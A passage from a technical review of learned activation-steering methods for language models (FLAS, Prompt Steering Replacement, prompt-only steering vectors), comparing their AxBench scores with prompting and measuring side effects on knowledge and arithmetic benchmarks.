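The velocity along this straight path is a₁ − a₀. The network learns to predict this velocity from aₜ, t and the description by minimising the squared error. To steer, the code starts from the current token's activation and runs the flow backwards part of the way to noise, using a description of the current text. It then runs the flow forwards using a description of the target concept. Going further back towards noise gives a stronger edit.

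On ten AxBench concepts, UniSteer scored 0.74 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for LoReFT. On Llama-3.2-1B it scored 0.36, below LoReFT's 0.42. Shi and colleagues give no prompting scores, so we can't tell how much of the gap UniSteer closes. UniSteer was trained on a random subset of AxBench's training data, which may overlap with the ten test concepts.

Jin and colleagues train FLAS's network v by gradient descent on the language-modelling objective that HyperSteer also uses. They use this instead of Lipman's training recipe because that recipe requires known endpoints, and nobody can say in advance which activation would make a model write well about wooden tables and number formats at once. Each training step draws T at random between 0.5 and 2, for the same purpose as factor sampling in RePS.

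Jin and colleagues also add a term to the loss that penalises similarity between concepts. Early in training, the language-modelling objective gives only a weak signal for telling concepts apart, and the network can settle on one direction for all of them. To calculate the penalty, they average each example's final-step velocity over all tokens, then take the mean cosine similarity between these averages for examples in the batch with different concepts. They add 0.1 times this value to the loss. Without the penalty, the held-out score on the 2B model falls from 1.015 to 0.932. The penalty matters more at strengths beyond the training range, such as T = 4, where the fluency rating is about 0.2 without it and 0.85 with it.

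The network that computes v is a single transformer layer, which Jin and colleagues call a FlowBlock. A frozen copy of the base model's first two layers encodes the description. Each token of the conversation then collects information from the description through cross-attention, which runs in the opposite direction in HyperSteer. Ordinary attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part follows. The FlowBlock has 98 million trainable parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B, compared with 2.6 billion and 9.2 billion for HyperSteer.

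With HyperSteer, processing the request takes more than three times as long because a second full-size network has to run, but the method adds almost no time after that. With FLAS, generation takes 52% longer on the 2B model and 39% longer on the 9B because the FlowBlock has to run three times for every new token.

### FLAS against prompting and HyperSteer

Jin and colleagues held out 500 concepts from the same collection of 16,000, trained on the rest, and tested on 100 of the held-out concepts. They steered at layer 20 with three steps and a flow time of 2.

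| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

On held-out concepts, FLAS beats HyperSteer by 0.407 on the 2B model and 0.179 on the 9B, and it beats prompting by 0.253 and 0.022. It therefore closes 264% of the gap between HyperSteer and prompting on the 2B model and 114% on the 9B. Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench. A method that Heyman and Vandeputte published the same month also beats prompting on both models, but it needs training for each concept.

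The 0.022 lead on the 9B model is too small to show that one method is better, because the choice of test concepts alone could produce a difference of that size. With the 2B model, FLAS scored 1.003 on all 500 held-out concepts, and Jin and colleagues estimated that a random set of 100 would usually score within 0.038 of that.

The prompting scores also come from the earlier papers, not from a new run. The original held-out list is not public, so prompting and FLAS were tested on different concepts. Jin and colleagues also let FLAS generate up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's original limit. This leaves more room to include the concept and may raise scores, since the judge is suspected of favoring long answers. These differences could easily explain the result on the 9B model, but probably not the 0.253 lead on the 2B model.

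The comparison puts FLAS at a disadvantage in one respect, because FLAS used the same flow time for every concept, while AxBench's procedure tunes the factor for each. The instructions in the flas-ai code repository describe choosing the best flow time per concept, which would probably raise the scores a little. But a fixed flow time makes the method much more practical, because a user can type in a new description and get an answer without any trial runs.

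FLAS can use a fixed strength because its scores depend much less on strength than older methods' scores do. Jin and colleagues varied the strength T from 0.5 to 4, which is twice the highest value used in training. On the 9B model, the concept rating rose steadily while the other two ratings stayed high. The scores for ReFT-r1 and the mean difference collapsed as their steering factors increased.

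The number of training concepts matters for FLAS as it does for HyperSteer. On the 2B model, FLAS overtook prompting between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and its score was still rising at 16,000. More concepts mainly improved the concept rating, while relevance and fluency changed little. With only 500 or 1,900 concepts, a longer flow time made up for part of the difference. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* later tested versions of FLAS and HyperSteer trained on just 500 concepts, and neither beat prompting when side effects were counted.

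"Held-out" is also a weaker condition than it may sound. Some of AxBench's labels are near-duplicates. Jin and colleagues' examples include "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". A random split can easily put one such label in the training set and the other in the test set. This may be why FLAS loses only 0.010 between held-in and held-out concepts on the 2B model. The scores show that FLAS can handle a new label of a familiar kind, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle a different type of instruction, such as a tone of voice or a rule about format.

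Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS for Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts. They compare this with prompting's score of 0.762 on Gemma-2-2B. That comparison is not very informative, because Qwen3-4B is larger and newer and would probably score higher with prompting too.

### How much the flow contributes

FLAS differs from HyperSteer in many ways, so its higher scores don't prove that the flow is responsible. The most useful evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who varied the number of steps. On held-out concepts with the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three. It scored 0.981, 1.011 and 1.020 with four, five and ten steps, showing no clear gain beyond three.

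With one step, FLAS gives each token a single displacement instead of a curved path. This version already beats prompting and accounts for 56% of FLAS's improvement over HyperSteer, so that share comes from something other than the flow, perhaps from computing a new displacement at every token or from the similarity penalty.

The rest may not require a flow either. Running one layer three times is much like running a three-layer network with shared weights, and the added depth alone might improve results. Jin and colleagues tested two and three FlowBlocks and saw no benefit, but only in the version that already took three steps. A version with three blocks and a single step would be a better test.

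Other changes to the design had small effects. Without attention to earlier tokens, the score fell only to 0.969. Information about the request helped HyperSteer a great deal, but the FlowBlock can get much of it without this attention, because it reads the residual stream at layer 20 at every token, and that stream already contains much of what came before. Steering at layer 10 gave 1.044, and layer 15 gave 0.946. Only cutting the connection to the description made the method fail, reducing the score to 0.109.

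Jin and colleagues also examined the paths, using a version with ten steps. The paths for all concepts started in a similar direction, then bent and separated. At a flow time of 2 or more, the late steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with each other but below 0.25 with the early steps. The changes also differed a lot between tokens: within a text, the total changes at two tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a steering vector would give exactly 1.

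The FLAS paper concludes that effective steering requires curved paths that vary by token, but its measurements show only that FLAS learned such paths. The training may have encouraged the curvature, because the similarity penalty applies only to the final step. The network has to separate the concepts by then but can treat them alike earlier. Measuring the paths of a version trained without the penalty would show whether the curvature comes from the language model or the loss.

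Two of the examples that Jin and colleagues selected to show FLAS's advantage also show that the steering score does not account for accuracy. In one, a user asks which of Nietzsche's ideas still influence modern culture, and the target concept is numerical references. The prompted model gives an ordinary answer without numbers and scores 0. FLAS makes the model invent a "High-Impact-Recall-Source" framework for rating philosophers, with codes such as "A10B5", and the answer scores 1.2. In the other, about why city lights hide the stars, the steered model attributes a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency. The judge gave both steered answers full marks for following the instruction because that rating measures only whether an answer is on topic.

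## Training the intervention to imitate what a prompt does inside the model

The methods described so far are trained on sample answers and make no use of how a prompt produces its effect. An instruction in the prompt can influence the answer only by changing the activations at later tokens. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs measured those changes and trained small interventions, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models, to reproduce them.

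### Prompting written as activation steering

Take a question x and a longer prompt x′ that adds a steering instruction to it. The model answers x′, which gives a response y′. It then processes that same response twice, once after x′ and once after x. At a given layer, the effect of the instruction on response token i is

Δᵢ = (h at token i after x′) − (h at token i after x)

Adding Δᵢ to the unsteered activation gives exactly the prompted activation, so prompting is a form of activation steering with a different vector for every token, layer and text. Because both runs process the same response, Δ contains only the effect of the instruction, whereas a mean difference between two sets of texts also includes anything else that differs between them.

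Δ is the total effect up to that layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also measured what each layer adds. They ran each layer on prompted activations from the layer below, then replaced the activations at the instruction's tokens with unsteered ones and compared the results.

These differences reduce to an ordinary steering vector if they all lie along a single direction, so that Δᵢ = cᵢv, and have the same size at every token, so that cᵢ is constant. Methods that add αv at every token implicitly assume both.

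The assumption that Δ is the same size at every token is false. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the size of Δ at layer 16 varied greatly. The instruction had a strong effect at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could still become sycophantic or not, and almost none on some other tokens. For instance, an answer that begins "That is a" can continue with "brilliant point" or "common misconception", but the next few words after either choice are much more predictable. They found similar variation with other traits and models.

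The effect also varies across layers. Some layers add almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine model-trait combinations, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for a single steering vector was either the last layer with a strong contribution or the one right after it. This makes sense because most of the instruction's effect has accumulated by that point.

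### A strength for each token

PSR keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary. It assumes that the right strength for a token can be computed from that token's activation before steering. There is a reason to expect this from the way attention works: how much a token takes from the instruction depends on a match between the instruction and the token's own activation. The intervention is

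h + α · λ(h) · v, with λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

The vector w and the number b form a small probe, and the maximum with zero is the standard ReLU function. Suppose h·w + b is −1.4 at a word in the middle of a phrase and 6 at a full stop. Then λ is 0 at the word and 6 at the full stop, so the intervention leaves the word unchanged and adds 6αv at the full stop. PSR has about twice as many trainable parameters per layer as a steering vector.

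If the probe's output were negative at every token, λ would be zero throughout and training would stall. To prevent this, Heyman and Vandeputte add a penalty when the values of λ over a response sum to less than 1. They left the penalty out on AxBench, where it lowered the scores.

Single-layer PSR intervenes at one layer of a model that isn't given the instruction, so it can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly only if later layers in the prompted model take nothing more from the instruction. All-layer PSR jointly trains a separate v, w and b for each layer.

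Either form can be trained with a matching loss or the usual language-modelling objective. The matching loss is the mean squared error between the original model's activations on x′ and y′ and the steered model's activations on x and y′. For single-layer PSR, it adds up the errors at the steered layer and all later ones, so it penalises an edit that fits its own layer but causes errors in later layers. The language-modelling objective only makes y′ more probable. Matching gives the optimiser thousands of target values per token at each layer, which is probably a better signal as long as the prompt's effect is worth copying.

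Heyman and Vandeputte filter the prompted answers before training on them. For personality traits, they sample 1,000 answers from the prompted model and have a judge rate each one for the trait and for coherence. They discard any answer that scores below half of the maximum on either. PSR is therefore trained only on answers where the prompt worked, which could help it outperform the prompt it imitates. The factor α could also help, since it can make the steering effect stronger than the prompt's.

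On AxBench, another model wrote the training responses, so the matching loss trains the intervention to copy how the instruction changes Gemma's activations while Gemma processes that model's answers.

### AxBench scores

Heyman and Vandeputte compared PSR under both losses with constant vectors, which steer every token with equal strength. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.075 on the 9B.

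| Intervention | 2B, language modelling | 2B, matching | 9B, language modelling | 9B, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, layer 20 | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.633 | 0.903 |
| PSR, layer 20 | 0.618 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.690 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 1.120 |

All-layer PSR with the matching loss beats prompting on both models, closing 163% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting on the 2B model and 110% on the 9B. The lead on the 9B model is only 0.045, or 0.066 over Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun of prompting, so it could be partly noise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also found all-layer PSR ahead of prompting on AxBench's measure, but that lead disappeared when the paper counted a wider range of side effects.

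Letting the steering strength vary by token raises the score of the best constant-vector design trained by matching by 0.088 on the 2B model and 0.067 on the 9B. This is a modest part of the total improvement. Constant vectors at all layers already outperform prompting on the 2B model and come within 0.022 of it on the 9B.

On the 9B model, the matching loss contributes the most, raising the score of constant vectors by 0.270 when one layer is steered and by 0.296 when all layers are. On the 2B model, matching lowers the score of a constant vector at one layer and barely changes it when all layers are steered, so the gain comes from steering every layer. Prompting works much better on the 9B model, which may explain the difference, since there is more to gain from copying it.

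The table has eight pairs that differ only in whether the strength varies by token. Varying it helps in six of them and raises the score by 0.04 on average. But it lowers the score by 0.102 for all-layer steering of the 2B model with language modelling, so it isn't a dependable improvement in itself.

On the 2B model, answers from all-layer PSR with matching include the concept much more often than answers from prompting, but address the request less well. The concept rating is 1.064 for PSR and 0.719 for prompting, while the relevance rating is 1.427 for PSR and 1.760 for prompting. On the 9B model, PSR raises the concept rating from prompting's 1.055 to 1.202 and lowers relevance only from 1.858 to 1.743. Fluency is slightly lower than with prompting on both models.

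Token-specific strengths mainly improve relevance over constant vectors at all layers, by 0.146 on the 2B model and 0.193 on the 9B. The concept rating changes by only about 0.05, rising on the 2B model and falling on the 9B. This fits the idea behind PSR, since an intervention that leaves many tokens unchanged should interfere less with the answer.

### Personality traits

Another test covers three traits: evil, sycophancy and making up facts. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Stronger steering usually raises the trait score and lowers coherence, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared each method at the strength where its coherence equals that of the prompted model. The trait scores of 88 and 50 quoted earlier for Llama-3.1-8B were measured at lower coherence. The trained methods in the table use the matching loss.

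| Trait score | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR scores higher than prompting on all three models, but by no more than one point on the two Llama models. Constant vectors at all layers do about as well on average, though Heyman and Vandeputte found it easier to set their strength too high. At one layer, varying the strength by token adds 9 to 25 points, but single-layer PSR still scores below prompting on every model. So steering all layers matters more than varying the strength here too.

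### Format rules

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a script can check, such as answering in JSON or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of format rule and fixed α at 1 instead of tuning it. The table shows the percentage of answers that follow the rule. Its interventions were trained with the language-modelling objective, which generally worked better than matching on this test.

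| Rule followed (%) | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
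| Prompting and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Prompting is clearly ahead on Gemma-2-9B, with 85.7% accuracy compared with 71.9% for all-layer PSR, and slightly ahead on Phi-3-mini. The two methods are about level on the other two models. All-layer PSR also produces less coherent text on Gemma-2-9B, scoring 82.3 out of 100 compared with 94.8 for prompting. The matching loss gives nearly the same accuracy on this model, 71.3%, with a coherence of 95.1.

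Part of the gap comes from rules that contain a number or phrase. A prompt can specify two sections or three, but PSR learns one intervention for the whole type of rule and cannot take the number as input. Without the five types that need such details, the gap between prompting and the better all-layer PSR on Gemma-2-9B shrinks from 13.8 points to 6.7. With those types excluded, all-layer PSR beats prompting on the other three models by 5 to 11 points.

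For several types of rule, the matching loss hardly fell during training, which suggests that no intervention along one direction per layer can reproduce what the prompt does. The language-modelling objective works better for these rules because it only requires the intervention to make the right answer probable. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions, but they did not test this.

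Token-specific strength makes a large difference when steering a single layer. A constant vector has almost no effect on three of the four models, while PSR reaches between 55% and 66%. Many format rules require a change only at certain places. To put an answer in quotation marks, the model has to change its behaviour at the beginning and end, and a constant push in between does nothing useful. Scale may also explain some of the difference. A vector trained at a factor of 1 can end up too short to have much effect (see the section on factor sampling). PSR's probe multiplies w by the activation, which is long, so it can produce a large strength from small trained values.

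Prompting and single-layer PSR work better together than either alone on all four models. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination cuts the failure rate from 14.3% to 6.9%. The instruction can supply details such as the number of sections, and PSR probably makes the model more likely to apply the rule at all. Even the constant vector, which barely helps on its own, raises accuracy when combined with a prompt, from 72.5% to 78.9% on Phi-3-mini. The combination lowers coherence by 2 to 6 points on the three smaller models, but hardly at all on Gemma-2-9B.

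### How close the imitation comes

Heyman and Vandeputte also checked whether PSR reproduces the prompt's activations. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's effect. A result of 0 means the steered activations match the prompted ones exactly, and 1 means they are no closer than an unsteered model's.

For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, all-layer PSR with the matching loss was closer to the prompted activations from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded prompt for the same trait was. All-layer constant vectors came close too. Single-layer constant vectors had an error above 1 at the layer where they act, but it fell below 1 in later layers. The later layers thus partly restore the uneven pattern a prompt would have produced. This may be why token-specific strengths add so little once the vectors act at every layer.

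Vectors that closely match a prompt's effect on activations can still be hard to interpret. All-layer PSR learned directions with low similarity to those of the all-layer constant vectors, even at layers where both reproduced the prompted activations well. Joint training lets each layer compensate for the others, so an individual vector may not show what a prompt does at that layer. To study a prompt's effect at each layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing one layer at a time within a prompted run, although all-layer PSR is their best steering method.

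Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved a related result about when steering can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect. They considered one attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens in proportion to weights, and held everything else fixed. They steered an earlier token that supplies the information rather than the token that receives it.

Suppose a later token gives weight 3 to the last token of the question and would give weight 1 to an added prompt token. To replace the prompt token, steering has to raise the question token's weight to 4 and change the content copied from it to three parts the question token's original content and one part the prompt token's. A single vector can do both if some direction changes the weight without changing the content that the head copies.

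But another token may weigh the two differently, say 1 to 2, and then the same vector no longer fits. Zhu and Zhu proved an upper bound on the resulting error that grows in proportion to the distance between the new token's state and the states where the vector does fit. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, errors also tended to grow with longer prompts and more steered tokens. Their result covers one head at one layer, not a whole model generating text freely, but it is a reason to expect long instructions to be harder to imitate with a fixed vector.

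### Do learned strengths help?

Wu and colleagues gained almost nothing from learning a strength for each token, training a gate to pick each factor from a short list, or applying the vector only where a probe measured the concept as weak. They gave no scores for these experiments.

In the closest comparison, PSR's results largely agree with those of Wu and colleagues. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector trained by matching scored 0.903, about the same as the RePS vector's 0.892, and with a learned strength it scored 0.900. Most of the evidence for token-specific strength comes from settings that Wu and colleagues don't report for their gates, such as steering at all layers or applying format rules. They would also have had difficulty detecting a gain of 0.04, since their repeated runs could differ by 0.05.

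Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that the benefit depends a lot on the task. Their method computes a strength from each activation much as PSR does, but allows negative values. It acts at every layer and takes its directions from separately trained classifiers, so it uses sample answers, ten per task, only to learn the strengths. Compared with using one fixed strength for all layers, the method raised average accuracy over 11 tasks from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.4% to 88.0% on Llama-3.1-70B.

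Averaged over four models, step-by-step reasoning improved by 34 points, translation by 22 and positive sentiment by only 1.5, while ornate style got 4.75 points worse. Similarly, varying the strength in PSR often helps greatly with format rules but hardly matters for personality traits at all layers.

Better placement may not be the only reason for these gains. Hsu and colleagues still reached 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B with random directions, more than the 65.1% from proper directions at a fixed strength. If the strength is h·c, the intervention becomes h + (h·c)d, which has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA. Training c can therefore teach the model a new computation, as finetuning does, rather than only when to apply an existing direction. The same concern applies to PSR, because its probe doubles the trainable parameters relative to a constant vector.

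A gate that only detects when to steer was much less effective. Hsu and colleagues tested DSAS, an earlier method that uses a classifier's output to scale a fixed strength. With the same steering directions, it scored 67.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and was slightly worse than fixed strength on Llama-3.2-1B. They point out that DSAS trains its gate to recognise when to steer, whereas their training rewards strengths that lead to the desired answer. DSAS also uses one overall scale for all layers, although activation vectors differ in length between layers.

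*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which tokens to steer, while keeping the direction, the strength and the share of tokens steered the same. One of the paper's gates, which choose the tokens, steers those whose activations are furthest from the target behaviour. Another also uses a running average to steer more often when the text has been off target for a while. On two models and three target behaviours, these gates changed the behaviour more and preserved fluency better than the other methods. Their advantage was largest when only a small share of tokens could be steered.

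## Learning the strength and steering only the prompt: gains and damage to other abilities

Gates turn steering on or off for each token. The prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which Bao and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses a simpler rule. It steers four tokens of the prompt and none of the answer. Training sets both its steering factor and its direction.

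The design responds to two complaints about earlier trained vectors: each concept needs its own search for a steering factor, and steering every token harms the answer even at the best factor. On AxBench, the search takes 140 trial answers per concept, ten at each of 14 factors. Yuntai Bao gives an example of the harm in a blog post about the work, *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (2026). A user asks about Rolf Dobelli's book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, and the target concept is video and multimedia content. With full-sequence steering, a small Gemma model writes that the book contains videos and interactive elements. With the prompt-only vector, it describes the book as a source for videos about faulty reasoning, which is possible.

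### Learning the factor with the direction

Bao and colleagues train α and v together by gradient descent. The results depend heavily on the learning rates and starting values, so the researchers worked out how both should change with the model's width n, the number of entries in the residual stream.

They assume that a typical entry of h is about as large in a wide model as in a narrow one. The entries of αv should then keep their size too, or steering would vanish or swamp the stream as models get wider. One training step changes αv by

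(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate. The entries of the last term are therefore about as large as the product of the two learning rates, and they keep their size only if

η_α · η_v ≈ a constant that does not depend on n

So the product of the two learning rates has to stay constant as the width n changes. If the direction's rate shrinks as 1/√n, the factor's has to grow as √n. The other two terms also require that neither starting value grow faster with n than its own learning rate. Bao and colleagues start the direction v with random entries of around 1/√n, a common choice for neural networks, and the factor at β√n, with β tuned between 1 and 8.

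Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so √n is 48. The best β for full-sequence steering was 2, which gives a starting factor of 96. Since v starts with a length of about 1, the first push has a length of about 96. With the factor fixed at 1, its length would be about 1, far below the 40 to 600 that Wu and colleagues aimed for with factor sampling.

The theory predicts how good settings change with width, but not what they are for any one model, so Bao and colleagues found them by grid search. Their experiments can't test the prediction. Their widest model is only 2.2 times as wide as the narrowest, so the factor's learning rate should differ by only about 1.5 times between them, which is too small a difference for a search that moved in steps of 2 to 10 times to detect. A test on ten concepts does support the more general advice to start with a large factor and let it learn faster than the direction.

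### How four tokens can steer a whole answer

At every layer, the model computes a key and a value from each token's residual stream. Attention uses the keys to select which earlier tokens to read from, and copies their values. The model stores all keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

PrOSV adds αv at one layer to the first two and last two prompt tokens while the model processes the prompt. This changes those tokens' keys and values from the next layer on, which affects every later token that attends to them. The model predicts the first word of the answer from the residual stream at the last prompt token, so steering that token affects the first word directly. After that, steering affects the answer only through the cached keys and values and the text already written.

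On Gemma, all four tokens come from the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, and not from the user's request. The first two mark the start of the text and of the user's turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. These tokens seem to matter more than their content suggests. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes earlier work in which giving a base model a chat model's activations at only the template tokens recovered much of the chat model's output distribution.

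Nothing variable comes before the first two tokens, so their altered keys and values are the same for every request. The last two come after the request, but their activations seem to vary little in the ways that matter for steering. In the blog post, Bao compared PrOSV with a rank-1 LoReFT for one concept, and the learned directions had cosine similarities above 0.96. The activation is nearly constant at template tokens, so LoReFT's edit there is close to a fixed vector.

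PrOSV's directions have cosine similarities below 0.25 with full-sequence directions for the same concepts, so a vector trained for every token can't simply be moved to four tokens. Bao and colleagues also tried an existing method that changes the cached keys and values without training. It did poorly, scoring 0.180 on ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B, though they tested it at only one strength.

They also compared choices of tokens on ten concepts. The table gives the best steering score in each search and, in brackets, the best concept rating, which may come from a different setting.

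| Steered tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Steering the whole prompt is the most reliable way to get the concept into the answer, but the answers are poor overall, worse than when both prompt and answer are steered. Bao and colleagues suggest that steering the whole prompt shifts attention towards the concept and away from the request. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mean-difference vectors. On a Gemma model, the highest usable steering factor was 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt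 tokens, and 50 for either the last prompt token alone or all answer tokens. Steering the tokens of the request may therefore do more harm than steering the answer. If so, a vector trained to steer only the answer would be a useful comparison for PrOSV, but Bao and colleagues did not train one.

They examined how steering affects attention in Gemma-2-2B on one request, how to make a cake. With full-sequence steering, three of the eight attention heads in the next layer attended mostly to the opening marker and barely to the words of the request. With PrOSV, the attention pattern stayed close to the unsteered one. This is a single example, but Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), also argue that steering harms reasoning mainly by drawing attention away from important tokens. Cheng and colleagues had found that, for refusal vectors, shifts in attention between tokens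 contribute little to the steering itself. If this is also true of topics, it may be possible to prevent most of the shift without weakening the steering.

### Scores on AxBench

Bao and colleagues trained vectors with language modelling and with a SimPO-based preference loss, which is the positive half of the RePS loss. They used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
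|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Full-sequence, language modelling, factor search | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Full-sequence, language modelling, learned factor | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| PrOSV, language modelling | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Full-sequence, RePS, factor search | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Full-sequence, SimPO, learned factor | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV, SimPO | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

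With the preference loss, PrOSV scores higher than prompting on the 2B model and on Qwen, but well below it on the 9B model. It closes only 7% of the gap between RePS and prompting on the 9B model, compared with 137% on Qwen. RePS closes 59% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting on the 9B model, and PrOSV closes 62%.

PrOSV leads prompting by 0.042 on Qwen, but this is about as large as the sampling error from testing only 100 concepts, so it is fairer to say that PrOSV matches prompting there. Its scores also vary more across concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.338, compared with 0.240 for prompting. On the 2B model, the language-modelling version's ten lowest-scoring concepts were all about code or mathematics, such as "end-of-comment markers in code".

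Bao and colleagues remark that prompting stops improving after the 9B model, while the vectors keep improving with larger models. AxBench's limit of 128 tokens per answer may partly explain this. Prompted Qwen scored 1.47 with up to 512 tokens, though on a different set of requests.

Most of the 0.155 improvement over RePS on Qwen comes from steering fewer tokens. Replacing the factor search with a learned factor adds 0.035, and steering four tokens instead of all of them adds 0.120. With language modelling, the learned factor adds more, 0.121.

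Part of RePS's deficit may come from choosing its factor on only five instructions. When Bao and colleagues chose the factor on all ten test instructions, RePS scored 1.138 on Qwen, slightly above PrOSV. This score is too optimistic because they used the test answers to pick the factor, but a more careful search would probably score between 0.947 and 1.138. So full-sequence directions may insert a concept nearly as well as PrOSV's, and the main difficulty may be finding the right strength. If so, the case for PrOSV depends more on convenience and on how steering affects the model's other abilities.

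### Knowledge and arithmetic under steering

To measure the damage, Bao and colleagues steered models towards 50 concepts while they answered questions from tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K. These are small selections from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The full-sequence vectors in this test have learned factors, whereas the original RePS vectors use a factor chosen for each concept. The table gives accuracy in percent.

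| Method | 2B, tinyMMLU | 2B, tinyGSM8K | 9B, tinyMMLU | 9B, tinyGSM8K | 32B, tinyMMLU | 32B, tinyGSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 53.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Full-sequence, language modelling | 41.5 | 10.7 | 54.2 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 6.6 |
| PrOSV, language modelling | 52.9 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Full-sequence, SimPO | 37.8 | 5.6 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 39.2 | 6.9 |
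| PrOSV, SimPO | 51.3 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 79.2 |

Full-sequence steering nearly eliminates arithmetic ability in all three models. Qwen's arithmetic score falls from 97.0% to 6.9% with the preference-trained vectors, compared with 79.2% with PrOSV and 93.4% with prompting. The size of this difference can't be inferred from AxBench, where the same full-sequence vectors score only 0.078 below prompting.

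The differences on tinyMMLU are smaller. With language modelling on the 9B model, PrOSV is only 1.2 points more accurate than full-sequence steering. A plausible reason is that steering every token can cause an error in any of the several written steps of a word problem, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one decision.

Prompting also lowers accuracy on every test. Bao and colleagues conclude that inserting a concept conflicts with the task, because the model has to bring an unrelated topic into its working as well as solve the problem. For arithmetic, the conflict shrinks as models improve. Prompting lowers the 2B model's arithmetic accuracy by 18 points but Qwen's by fewer than 4.

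Some of the apparent damage comes from how answers are marked. One problem asks for the total cost of a food order. When PrOSV steers Qwen towards the concept of programming constructs, the model writes a correct Python program for the total but never states the number. Bao and colleagues count this as wrong because the model did not do the arithmetic itself.

But the task conflict doesn't explain why PrOSV loses more accuracy than prompting. On Qwen's arithmetic answers, the judge gave prompting a concept rating of 1.55 and PrOSV 1.02, so prompting inserted more of the concept, yet its accuracy was 14 points higher. The gap in concept ratings was wider on the 2B model, where PrOSV scored only 0.36 and prompting 1.12, yet PrOSV's accuracy was 11 points lower. PrOSV does much less damage than full-sequence steering, but it still impairs arithmetic, even when it largely fails to insert the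 concept.

The damage also varies a lot between concepts. On the 9B model, the standard deviation of PrOSV's arithmetic accuracy was 20.3 points with the preference loss, compared with 5.8 for prompting. The average of 66.8% therefore includes some concepts where steering does little harm and others where it does a great deal.

### Longer prompts

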